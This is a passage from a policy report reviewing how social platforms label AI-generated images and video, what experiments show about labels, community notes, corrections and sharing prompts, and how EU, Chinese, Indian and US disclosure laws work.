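| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
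| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

The two scores of 67% are what we would expect if each AI company supplied about a third of the test files and each platform missed one company's files. LinkedIn reads C2PA metadata but not the IPTC field that Meta's tool fills in. Pinterest reads both, but it can't interpret the more complex form of C2PA metadata that Google uses. A platform that combined the two readers would have labelled nearly everything in the test, so most of the missed files could be labelled by making existing systems compatible. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of metadata into every file.

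Instagram's result is the strangest because its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Instagram seems not to examine C2PA metadata.

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The two rounds used different sets of tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Google had also begun adding C2PA metadata more consistently. Results also varied with the device used for uploading, which suggests that some files lose their marks before the platform can read them.

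These audits are an easy test for the platforms. The files came from three of the largest AI companies, all of which have promised to mark their output, and were uploaded more or less straight from the generator. Files from someone trying to deceive viewers would be harder to identify.

### Posts already in circulation

For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, AI Forensics examined other people's posts to find out what viewers come across. In June 2025, it searched TikTok and Instagram from Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #trump. Two people independently examined the top 30 results for each search without seeing captions or labels, so that labels couldn't influence them. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, compared with about 5% on Instagram.

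On TikTok, 58% of the AI posts had no label or disclosure in the first round, and 41% had none in the second, ten days later. Each round included only 160 to 180 AI posts and the results differed widely, so "about half" is a rough figure. Creators had added all but one of the labels on the TikTok videos. Instagram had labelled three of 13 AI posts.

From 13 August to 13 September 2025, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), also at AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos. They checked the labels on about 25,000 posts from accounts that published only AI content.

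| Status of the post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No label or disclosure | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Creator used TikTok's official label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Creator mentioned AI in the caption or hashtags | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok added its own label | 347 | 1.4% |
| TikTok's internal data apparently marked the post as not AI | 293 | 1.2% |

The researchers conclude that TikTok itself labels less than 1.38% of AI content. The last row depends on how they interpret a hidden value in TikTok's data. If they are right, TikTok's system wrongly cleared almost as many of these posts as it labelled.

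The 1.4% seems to conflict with the third of test posts that TikTok labelled in March 2026. Part of the explanation is that creators had already labelled or disclosed 42% of the posts, leaving fewer for TikTok to catch. But TikTok labelled only 2.4% of the posts that creators hadn't disclosed (347 of 14,574). The tools used to make the videos probably matter more. Indicator used generators that mostly mark their files, whereas these accounts used whatever produced videos cheaply, and may have edited the results in software that doesn't preserve marks. TikTok may also have improved in the six months between the two tests. Indicator's October audit, which was closer in time, found TikTok labelling nothing from outside its own app, which fits the 1.4% well.

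In late 2025, an ordinary viewer would therefore have seen official labels on about 32% of the AI videos from these accounts, or some disclosure on 43% if we include captions. Most of these disclosures depended on creators' honesty. If a creator wanted people to think a video was real, the chance of a label was probably closer to 2.4%, the share TikTok labelled itself, so viewers who relied on the higher figures would trust unlabelled videos too much.

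The sample is also biased. Stanusch and colleagues found the accounts by training a new TikTok account, run from Italy, to show an interest in AI videos, and TikTok then recommended many videos of AI-generated women. Accounts that post only AI content are also easy to recognise, and a single convincing fake on an otherwise ordinary account would never have entered the sample. Such a post seems less likely than most to have a label, so the true labelling rate may be lower.

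Labelled and unlabelled AI videos attracted similar engagement in both studies. That doesn't show that labels have no effect, because creators chose which videos to label.

### Where labels get lost

One video in the June 2025 search results shows how a disclosure can disappear without any AI company doing anything wrong. Its creator, who specialises in AI videos of explosions, posted it on YouTube and said in the description that it was AI-generated. Someone then reposted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran, without the description or a label.

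Platforms often discard the metadata that is meant to travel with a file and identify it as AI-made. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video carrying this metadata to eight major platforms, and all eight stripped it, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, in the expandable description. Anyone who downloaded the clip from one of these platforms and reposted it elsewhere would have uploaded a file without its original credentials. The Haifa video seems to have spread in a similar way, probably starting on TikTok before it reached Facebook. Weeks later, the Oversight Board found several copies on Meta's platforms, none of them with a label.

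A watermark in the picture is more likely than metadata to survive a move between platforms, but the next platform has to be able to detect it. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark, while Meta uses its own, Content Seal, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication. *Drowning in AI Slop* checked pictures from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway before uploading them to social media. All six carried C2PA metadata, but Google's tool found SynthID only in those from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. OpenAI's checker recognised only the OpenAI picture, even though the Gemini and Runway pictures also had SynthID.

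Public detectors that look for a company's AI mark are supposed to let anyone check a suspicious image. In August 2026, as new laws on marking AI content took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies that offer AI tools. Seven didn't seem to have one. In a study of 243 tests, only one of the other six detectors correctly identified every image from its own company's AI tool. A negative result from any of these detectors is not much help to someone checking a viral photograph, because it may mean that the image is real, that another company's AI made it, or that the mark has been lost.

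When software can't read a mark in the media, labelling depends on the uploader. Only 10% of the creators in the TikTok study labelled consistently, and about 30% never did. The rest labelled only some of their AI posts, which looks more like indifference than intent to deceive. Enforcement has been light. Meta told the Oversight Board that it penalised people for not declaring AI only after repeated failures, and only when a case reached its in-house staff. All of these audits predate Meta's stricter rules of December 2026.

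On TikTok in June 2025, 53% of posts made entirely with AI had a label, compared with 17% of posts that mixed AI and real imagery. Perhaps creators thought a few AI scenes didn't need a label. The gap matters because mixing real and invented footage can make a false story look convincing.

Some labels are hard to find. When Meta detects that AI modified a post rather than generated it, viewers have to open the post's options menu to see the label. In June 2025, Instagram's web version showed no AI labels. Disclosures buried in captions were a smaller problem on TikTok. Of the accounts that mentioned AI in their captions, 85% did so within the first 80 characters, with a hashtag such as "#ai" counting as disclosure.

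Disclosure may be worse in advertising, though the evidence comes from Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the company ran 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads through its own detector, which flagged 3,379 as AI-made or manipulated. Only two of those mentioned AI in the ad's text, and none of the 971 files the company checked had any provenance metadata.

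These figures don't measure platform labels, because an ad can have a label from Meta without mentioning AI in its text. The missing metadata doesn't prove that advertisers never added any, because Resemble AI collected the files from Meta's archive, and Meta's processing may have removed it. The count of 3,379 also depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary files (a hypothetical rate), more than half of the files it flagged would be genuine.

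### Labels on media that AI did not make

Wrongly labelling real media is a problem for any platform that uses a classifier to raise its coverage. Suppose people upload a million items, 10% of them AI-made, and the classifier catches 70% of the AI items and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It labels 70,000 of the 100,000 AI items and 9,000 of the 900,000 real ones. Because real items outnumber AI items nine to one, about 11% of the 79,000 labels are wrong, even though the classifier flags only 1% of real items.

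The platform can adjust how readily the software flags uploads as AI-generated, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The three settings below, with invented error rates, apply to the same million uploads.

| Setting | AI items labelled | Real items wrongly labelled | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 50,000 | 900 | 2% |
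| Middle (catches 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 70,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Suspicious (catches 85%, wrongly flags 3%) | 85,000 | 27,000 | 24% |

The share of uploads that are AI-made matters just as much, so the same software could seem reliable on one platform and error-prone on another. At the middle setting, if 25% of uploads were AI-made, as in the TikTok search results, about 4% of labels would be wrong. If the share were 5%, roughly what AI Forensics found on Instagram, 21% of labels would be wrong.

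Checking for marks avoids most of these false labels. The simplified watermark detector that requires 32 matches out of 40 would wrongly label only about 80 of the 900,000 real items, but it would miss all AI media without the mark. A platform could reasonably show a firm label when it finds a mark and use the classifier only to send doubtful items to human reviewers, though paying the reviewers would add a cost.

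A platform can read an image's metadata correctly and still apply a false label, as the complaints about Meta's "Made with AI" label showed. The photography site PetaPixel found in tests that using Photoshop's AI tool to change even a "tiny speck" would trigger that label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The metadata correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but the label's wording implied that AI had made the whole picture.

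After changing the label's wording to "AI info", Meta moved it into the options menu for AI-edited posts, which spared photographers most of the embarrassment. But a serious deception made by editing a real photograph now gets the same half-hidden label as a photograph with a speck retouched. Complaints have also continued. Vít writes in *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, that "AI info" can still appear on pictures that people simply took.

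Photographers whose work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that describe a way to appeal against an AI label on human-made work. TikTok and YouTube say users can't remove such a label themselves, and neither describes an appeal process.

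## Field trials and comparisons: what works better than a plain AI label

Audits count labels but can't show how a label affects the people who see it. The best test would be for a platform to show its AI label to a random half of its users and compare what the two halves like and share. No platform seems to have published such an experiment, and outsiders can't run one. Researchers working on a live platform without its help can post, reply, send messages or buy advertising, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments*, but they don't control the underlying system, so they can't switch a label on or off. Most of the field evidence therefore comes from platform data collected before and after a rule changed, and from advertising, where the advertiser decides what to disclose.

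### Likes and plays after a disclosure rule

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI content. Posts that people knew were AI-made got 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% fewer comments and shares combined, according to a summary in the newsletter Science Says, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*.

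A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes on TikTok in the same months, such as viewers growing tired of AI videos. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, and disclosure reduced engagement there too. They found that engagement fell because viewers felt less of a bond with the creator, not because they doubted the quality or disliked AI in general. The bond weakened partly because viewers thought the creator had put in less effort. Ratings of effort fell by 15.6% and connection by 14.5%. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to need skill, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters.

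If that explanation is right, we can infer little from the lost likes about whether labels protect viewers from deception. The label weakens the audience's relationship with the creator, which matters to a travel vlogger but hardly at all to an anonymous page posting fake war footage, because viewers don't share that footage out of closeness to whoever uploaded it.

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 325 and 371 people, in which participants saw Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Wessel told Copenhagen Business School that engagement was lower with an AI label even though the content was identical, and the drop was much smaller for AI-enhanced pictures than for fully generated ones. The drop was largest for emotional posts, as we would expect if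 the label mainly damages a personal bond.

In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied another large video platform. They compared video categories that contain a lot of AI content with categories that contain little, before and after a disclosure policy. For example, if plays fell by 10% in the AI-heavy categories and by 4% elsewhere (invented figures), the estimated effect of the policy would be a six-point drop, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Plays and likes of AI videos fell after the policy, but labeled AI videos got more engagement than unlabeled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label.

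Li and colleagues suggest that openness eased viewers' distrust. An equally likely explanation is that creators who follow the rules make better videos or have more followers. The researchers call their findings preliminary and plan to address this problem next. AI Forensics' comparison of labelled and unlabelled TikTok videos has the same weakness, so the before-and-after figures are a better guide.

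### Where the advertising industry's "one third" comes from

In August 2026 the IAB, a trade body for online advertising, published new guidance on when an ad needs an AI label. MediaPost's *IAB* (2026) reported it under the headline claim that AI labelling cuts the click-through rate (the share of ad views that lead to a click) by a third. PPC Land (2026) traces the figure, more exactly 31.5%, to New York University's Stern School of Business, not the IAB.

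Anindya Ghose and Hyesoo Lee of NYU and Vilma Todri and Panagiotis Adamopoulos of Emory University compared ads by human experts, the same ads modified by AI, and ads that AI created from scratch. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, fully AI-made ads raised click-through by up to 19% compared with the experts' ads, AI-modified ads brought no significant improvement, and telling people that AI had made an ad cut click-through by 31.5%. The Decoder reports that the 31.5% figure comes from a field test. Academics measured real clicks, so the result is better evidence than a survey. However, it is one trial, and the organisation that made the figure famous represents companies that would rather not label.

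The fall in clicks also depends on what the labelled ads are compared with, which NYU Stern doesn't specify. According to a HackerNoon article, the baseline was the human experts' ads. In that case, if unlabelled AI ads did 19% better than the experts' ads, labelling reduced their clicks by about 42% (0.685 ÷ 1.19 = 0.58). If the baseline was instead the same AI ads without a label, the labelled ones did about 18% worse than the experts' ads (1.19 × 0.685 = 0.82). Under either baseline, labelled AI ads got fewer clicks than the experts' ads.

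Few people click on display ads. *AI in disguise*, a study of ads from more than 7,000 advertisers, recorded 116 million clicks in over 16 billion views, or about seven per 1,000. At that rate, a 31.5% fall means about five clicks per 1,000 views instead of seven. The study involved no labels, but it found that AI-made images beat human-made ones only when they didn't look like AI. Viewers seem to click less on ads they suspect are AI-made, and a label may mostly alert people who wouldn't have noticed.

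The IAB accepts the loss of clicks where AI could mislead consumers and objects to labels only where it couldn't. It also cites a survey in which 73% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers said that knowing an ad was AI-made would make them more likely to buy or make no difference. This could be consistent with a one-third fall in clicks, because the other 27% might be put off, and if all of them stopped clicking, clicks would fall by about that much.

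We can't tell from fewer clicks on a shampoo ad whether fewer people believe a fake photograph. But the guidance may still produce useful data, because it calls for companies to run controlled pilots between months six and twelve that measure both clicks and whether people notice the labels.

### The same correction from three sources

In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) tested three possible sources of warnings about false pictures. Their preregistered experiment, run in April 2025, included 1,018 people, representative of the Dutch population. They used X's image generator, Grok, to illustrate false claims about climate change and immigration. One picture showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another showed refugees pitching tents in a public park. They first tried out 30 images on 100 people and kept ten, leaving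 out those that were obviously fake or highly convincing.

Each participant saw one post for at least 12 seconds, with an AI label, a fact-check label, a community note or nothing. Participants in all three intervention groups were told that the photo was created with AI and that the claim was misleading, and only the source of this message differed. The experiment therefore mainly compares sources, and it doesn't test a plain AI label. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how credible the image was and how far they agreed that the event had happened.

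| Post shown with | Credibility of the image | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The differences between the four groups were not statistically significant for either outcome. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels had little effect overall, which is more negative than it needs to be. In standard deviations, the AI label lowered credibility by about 0.13 and belief by 0.12, the fact-check label lowered them by 0.15 and 0.16, and the note by 0.23 and 0.19. With about 255 people in each group, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.17, so the results are consistent with an effect as large as the 0.14 SD that Wittenberg's team found for "AI-Generated".

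The researchers tested whether any of the four groups differed from the others, which is not a sensitive way to detect whether having a label is better than having none. In the three labelled groups combined, credibility was about 0.17 SD lower and belief 0.16 SD lower than in the unlabelled group, with a margin of error of 0.14. This comparison, which the researchers didn't plan in advance, suggests that labels worked a little, but the experiment was too small to rank them.

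The community note did better on immigration. Among the 516 people who saw those posts, it lowered belief in the claim from 3.31 to 2.56 (0.37 SD), the only significant difference between a label and the control group. It also reduced the image's credibility most among people hostile to immigration, the opposite of motivated dismissal. Each extra point of hostility on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.55 points more credibility without a note, but only 0.26 with one. However, these people's credibility ratings also had more room to drop because they found the pictures more credible to begin with.

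Chance may explain some of the note's advantage, because the climate posts showed no similar effect. People were also worse at remembering that readers had added the note than at remembering the fact-checkers' label. Seeing the fact-check label explained 24% of the variation in who recalled one, while seeing the note explained 5%. If few participants noticed who had written the correction, trust in fellow users is unlikely to be why the note worked better.

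### Community Notes arrive after most of the reposts

The Dutch note was a short standard message. On X, volunteers write notes that explain what is wrong with a post and usually link to a source. A note appears under the post only if contributors who tend to disagree with one another rate it helpful. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system.

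In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured how posts spread after receiving a note. They followed about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared each post that received one with a group of posts that didn't, weighted to match the noted post's spread until the note appeared. After that, noted posts got about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than the comparison, but only about 14% fewer views.

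Over a post's whole life, however, the note reduced reposts by only about 11%, because notes arrive late. If a 46% cut in reposts after the note appeared amounts to an 11% cut in the total, only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come at that point (0.11 ÷ 0.46 = 0.24).

Many misleading posts never get a note, because nobody proposes one or the contributors don't agree in time. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that introducing the feature had reduced engagement with misleading posts in general. They suspected that notes came too late for the early, most viral stage. Their finding is compatible with notes reducing reposts of the posts that do get them. If one misleading post in five got a note, and each note prevented 11% of reposts, total reposts of misleading posts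 would fall by about 2%, which is very hard to detect.

Posts with notes also differ from posts without them, even after careful matching, since contributors may agree fastest on the most blatant falsehoods. Both studies cover misleading posts of every kind, so neither shows whether notes work better or worse on AI images. One reason to expect them to work better is that X can attach a note about a picture to other posts that use the same picture, so a fake that hundreds of accounts repost needs only one note. An AI label on one copy doesn't carry over to the others unless the platform recognises them.

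### A warning before and a correction after

A detailed correction does more than a warning, but it takes longer to write. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested warnings and corrections on text, separately and together. In their main experiment, 620 Americans read either a neutral introduction to economics or a 366-word article arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everybody. The researchers had ChatGPT write the arguments, including invented professors and statistics.

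Some readers saw a 301-word warning before reading the arguments, saying that AI systems can be biased and can fabricate evidence. Others saw a 77-word correction after reading them, saying that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading and listing the main criticisms of the theory. Another group got both. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated statements, such as one that lower taxes for high earners would benefit all of society.

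| What came with the misleading article | How far readers still leaned towards its view, compared with people who never read it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 SD |
| Warning before | 0.60 SD |
| Correction after | 0.48 SD |
| Both | 0.20 SD |

These values are approximate, calculated from the paper's test statistics. The warning alone didn't have a significant effect, although it made people trust AI-generated information less in general. The correction alone had a significant effect, and combining the two worked better than either. The remaining 0.20 was too small to distinguish from zero, so the paper describes the influence as eliminated. But with about 103 people per group, the margin of error is 0.27, so much of the influence could have remained.

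The warning alone removed about 0.25 SD and the correction alone about 0.36. Together they removed 0.65, close to the sum of 0.61. Spearing, Gile and colleagues suggest that the warning may need a correction to support it, since a distrustful reader who knows little economics still can't find the flaw in an argument. That is plausible, but the results would be explained equally well if the two effects simply add together.

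In an earlier experiment with 603 people, some readers saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, below an article. The disclaimer changed neither readers' trust in AI nor their agreement with the article.

The successful treatment would be hard to use at scale. The warning and correction totaled 378 words, more than the article they corrected, and participants had to stay on each page for a minimum time. The correction also gave readers new arguments against the theory. The comparison group never saw these arguments, so some of the return towards that group's average may have come from ordinary persuasion rather than from reversing the article's effect. A correction that only restores the facts might achieve less.

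Nobody seems to have tested the combination on fake images. For the Haifa video, it would mean a notice before the clip and, below it, an account of where the footage came from and what really happened in the city, so that viewers could replace the false story with the true one. The notice can also make people trust accurate content nearby less. When Spearing and colleagues warned people about the deepfake witness to a hit-and-run, those people also rated a narrator's introduction to the video as less reliable.

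### Marking what is genuine

Some publishers and camera makers would prefer to label real photographs and leave fakes unmarked. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the US and UK social media posts with and without information about who had made each picture and how it had been edited. The information often made people doubt deceptive media, particularly when it revealed that a picture combined several images.

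Some participants also disbelieved genuine media when its provenance record was incomplete or the software couldn't validate it. Platforms often strip or damage these records. Participants also confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture, although a valid signature doesn't make the caption true.

A familiar photo credit may provide some of the same benefit. In the newsletter experiment by Adena's team, readers were about four percentage points less likely to think a genuine photograph was AI-generated when the credit named the news agency, but the margin of error is about five points, so this could be chance. If the effect held up in a larger sample, it would be an easy improvement because news sites already have the credits.

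Like Pennycook's "TRUE" stamp, marks on genuine media have to be common before people can learn much from their absence. Most photos people post come from phones and reach the platform without a usable provenance record. A witness to a bombing may also have good reason not to attach a name to the footage.

### Credits that name the maker and the process

Credits can also tell viewers who made an AI-generated picture, with what tools and why. This seems to help honest creators more than it protects viewers. Based on the TikTok research, Science Says recommends that creators explain the work they put in, and Carney and colleagues found that engagement falls less when a disclosure signals more effort. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to an AI-made news image when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was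 saving money or gave only a simple disclaimer. Even so, readers trusted the organisation less than when it used a photograph.

LeeYouk and Karahalios's own system goes further by keeping a history of each creator's disclosures that viewers can check. The aim is to make someone who has declared their AI use fifty times look more trustworthy than someone who never has. In their small trial, viewers consulted these histories, but a history may not predict honesty. A propagandist could declare AI use on dozens of harmless landscapes and then post one undeclared fake, while an honest newcomer would have no history at all. To limit this problem, the system runs its own detector on each image, although participants doubted the detector's reliability.

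Nobody seems to have measured whether credits make people less likely to believe a false claim, which is the question that matters most here.

### Asking people to think before they share

Prompts aim to change what people share without first changing what they believe. The best-known version reminds people about accuracy without mentioning the post, for instance by asking them to rate one unrelated headline. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. Prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group and had little effect on their intention to share true ones. The reduction didn't fade significantly over successive headlines in a session, but months of scrolling would be a much harder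 test.

All 20 experiments came from one research group and measured intentions rather than actual behaviour. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), which reports a field experiment by the same group, provides some evidence about behaviour. The researchers privately messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, asking how accurate a single non-political headline was. Afterwards, the users shared links from somewhat more reliable news sites.

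In 2021 TikTok began putting a caution banner on videos that fact-checkers had reviewed without reaching a conclusion, and asking anyone who tried to share one whether they were sure. The company said that in tests viewers shared these videos 24% less and liked them 7% less. These are TikTok's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the banner from that of the question because the two were introduced together. The larger drop in sharing suggests that the question may have had an effect of its own, since the banner would presumably discourage likes as well as shares, while the question appears only when someone tries to share.

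An accuracy reminder helps only people who could have spotted the problem with a moment's thought. People can often do that with a headline about the Pope endorsing a candidate, but less often with a realistic video of a damaged street. For convincing AI fakes, a prompt that gives a reason for doubt, such as "this video was made with AI", seems more promising than a general reminder about accuracy. Nobody seems to have published a field test of such a prompt.

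### Showing the post to fewer people

A platform can also leave a post up but recommend it less. Facebook said in 2018 that it cut a story's future views by more than 80% on average after fact-checkers rated the story false, far more than the 14% reduction from a note on X. Outsiders can't easily check Facebook's figure because only the company knows how many people would otherwise have seen the story.

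The reduction applies only to future spread. If a quarter of a post's spread is still to come, as with the average noted post on X, even an 80% cut removes only a fifth of the total. The table does the same calculation for earlier action, treating reposts and views as interchangeable for simplicity.

| Share of the spread still to come | Total spread prevented by a 46% cut (a note) | Total spread prevented by an 80% cut (reduced distribution) |
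|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 23% | 40% |
| 75% | 35% | 60% |

Adding a note when half of a post's spread is still to come prevents slightly more spread than demoting the post when a quarter is left. Speed therefore matters about as much as the choice of tool. A platform could act early and still use demotion by temporarily limiting a post's reach while fact-checkers review it, but this would also slow some accurate posts during the hours when news is most useful.

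Mistakes are also harder to notice when a platform reduces a post's distribution than when it adds a label. A photographer whose real picture gets an AI label can see it and complain, but someone whose post reaches fewer people may never find out why. Reduced distribution also gives no warning to people who still see the post. These drawbacks are easier to justify when platforms demote posts found to be false than when they demote all AI-generated posts, which would include the wind-farm picture as well as the fake bombing.

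### How the options compare

The belief figures come from different experiments with different materials, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Option | Effect on belief in false posts | Effect on spread | Effect on true content | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI label | Falls by about 0.14 to 0.23 SD | 7% to 8% fewer likes on TikTok; little change in stated sharing | Lowers belief in true posts with AI images | Good for belief; weaker for behaviour |
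| AI label that also says the post could mislead | Falls by about 0.12 to 0.34 SD | Small fall in stated sharing | Not tested | Two survey experiments that disagree on size |
| Fact-check label | Falls by about 28% for headlines; 0.16 SD for AI images, not significant | Stated sharing of false headlines falls by about 25% | Can make unlabelled false posts more believable | Strong for headlines, weak for AI images |
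| Community note | Falls by about 0.19 SD, not significant; 0.37 SD on immigration | About 46% fewer reposts once it appears, 11% over the post's life | Little tested | Good on reposts for misinformation in general; one experiment on AI images |
| Warning plus detailed correction | Removes about three-quarters of an article's influence | Not measured | Lowers trust in AI-written information generally | One experiment, on text |
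| Marks and records on authentic media | Often raises doubt about deceptive images | Not measured | Incomplete records make some people doubt genuine images | One experiment with 595 people |
| Credits for the maker and process | Unknown | Reduces the loss of engagement for honest creators | Probably helpful | Small trials and indirect evidence |
| Prompts before sharing | Not aimed at belief | Intended sharing of false headlines falls by 10%; 24% fewer shares on TikTok with a banner | Little effect on sharing of true headlines | Many experiments by one group; one company's figure |
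| Reduced distribution | None on people who still see the post | More than 80% fewer future views on Facebook | Hides accurate posts that the platform demotes by mistake | One company's figure |

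## What the evidence means for watermarking and disclosure law

Most new disclosure laws rely on a plain statement that AI made the media, usually backed by a hidden mark in the file. The European Union's rules are the most detailed, and they have applied since 2 August 2026.

### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider, the company that supplies an AI system, and the deployer, whoever uses it professionally. If an advertising agency makes a video with OpenAI's software, OpenAI is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The provider must put a detectable, machine-readable mark in the images, video, audio and text its system produces. The deployer must tell viewers when it publishes a deep fake. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the agency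 can't rely on OpenAI's hidden mark for this, because viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The legal meaning of "deep fake" is wider than the everyday one. It covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission includes anything that could plausibly exist, even if nobody intends to deceive. A realistic AI picture of a wind farm would therefore probably need a label even beside an accurate article, because readers would take it for a photograph. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower wouldn't need one. A real photograph usually wouldn't need one after colour correction or the removal of a passer-by, which should spare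 photographers some of the trouble they had with Meta's "Made with AI" label.

Art and satire get a lighter rule. Anyone who puts a deep fake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The ordinary rule applies if the audience might not realise that a video is satire, or if the work is partly meant to inform.

AI-written text needs a label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then it needs none if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must check the facts, not just the grammar. Pictures have no such exception, so a newspaper can print a fact-checked AI article without a label but must label a realistic AI picture beside it. Experiments have found that AI labels lower belief in true claims in both text and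 pictures. Treating them differently is still defensible, because AI origin matters more for a picture than for a claim that an editor has checked.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show national authorities that its own measures are adequate, according to the Commission's policy page.

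Providers who sign must generally use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough yet. As an invented example, suppose the metadata survives posting 30% of the time and the watermark 80% of the time. If the two fail independently, at least one survives in 86% of cases (1 − 0.7 × 0.2). The figure would be lower if the same editing tended to destroy both, and anyone trying to hide a file's origin will attack both.

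Bontcheva and colleagues also require signatories to offer a detector, normally free, with unlimited free use for fact-checkers, journalists and researchers. The detector should report whether its answer rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. Software that recognises AI media after someone has removed the marks is optional, because the experts didn't consider it mature enough.

Deployers who sign the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content commit to using an icon or label that people will notice under normal conditions. It should be part of the content itself unless the platform's interface can display it on top (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The EU supplies an icon in three variants, which deployers may use or replace with an equivalent. The Code will be reviewed at least every two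 years, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, including 103 that signed the part for providers (European Commission, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed as providers, but xAI, Midjourney and TikTok did not. The deployers that signed include advertising agencies, news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, which are unlikely to post fake war footage.

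Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duties, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add marks, so that requirement has applied to them for only days, and every published audit of platform labelling predates it.

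### China, India and the United States

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated media (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). Under Article 6, a platform that finds a hidden label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If only the uploader has declared it, the platform must label the content as possibly AI-generated, and if the platform has found only traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected. This wording reflects the strength of the evidence, but viewers in Gong and colleagues' study were more inclined to avoid videos with a hedged label than videos with a clear one. A Chinese creator whom the software wrongly suspects could therefore lose more viewers than one who openly uses AI.

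India's government published draft rules in October 2025 that would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture. The final rules of February 2026 require a prominent label instead. Large platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is AI-made and use technical measures to check the answer.

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI companies whose systems have more than a million monthly users. Under a 2025 amendment, it took effect on the same day as the EU's rules. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer a free detector, and let users choose whether to add a visible label. From January 2027, large platforms must check the files they distribute for standard provenance data, let viewers inspect it, and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, camera and phone makers must let people add such data to real pictures.

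New York requires advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-made person who isn't recognisable as anyone real. That definition excludes a fake Talarico, and the law covers only commercial advertising.

| Law | Hidden mark | Visible label | Duty on platforms to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Required of AI companies | Required of professional users, for deep fakes and some text | None under Article 50 |
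| China's measures | Required | Required | Check uploads and label them |
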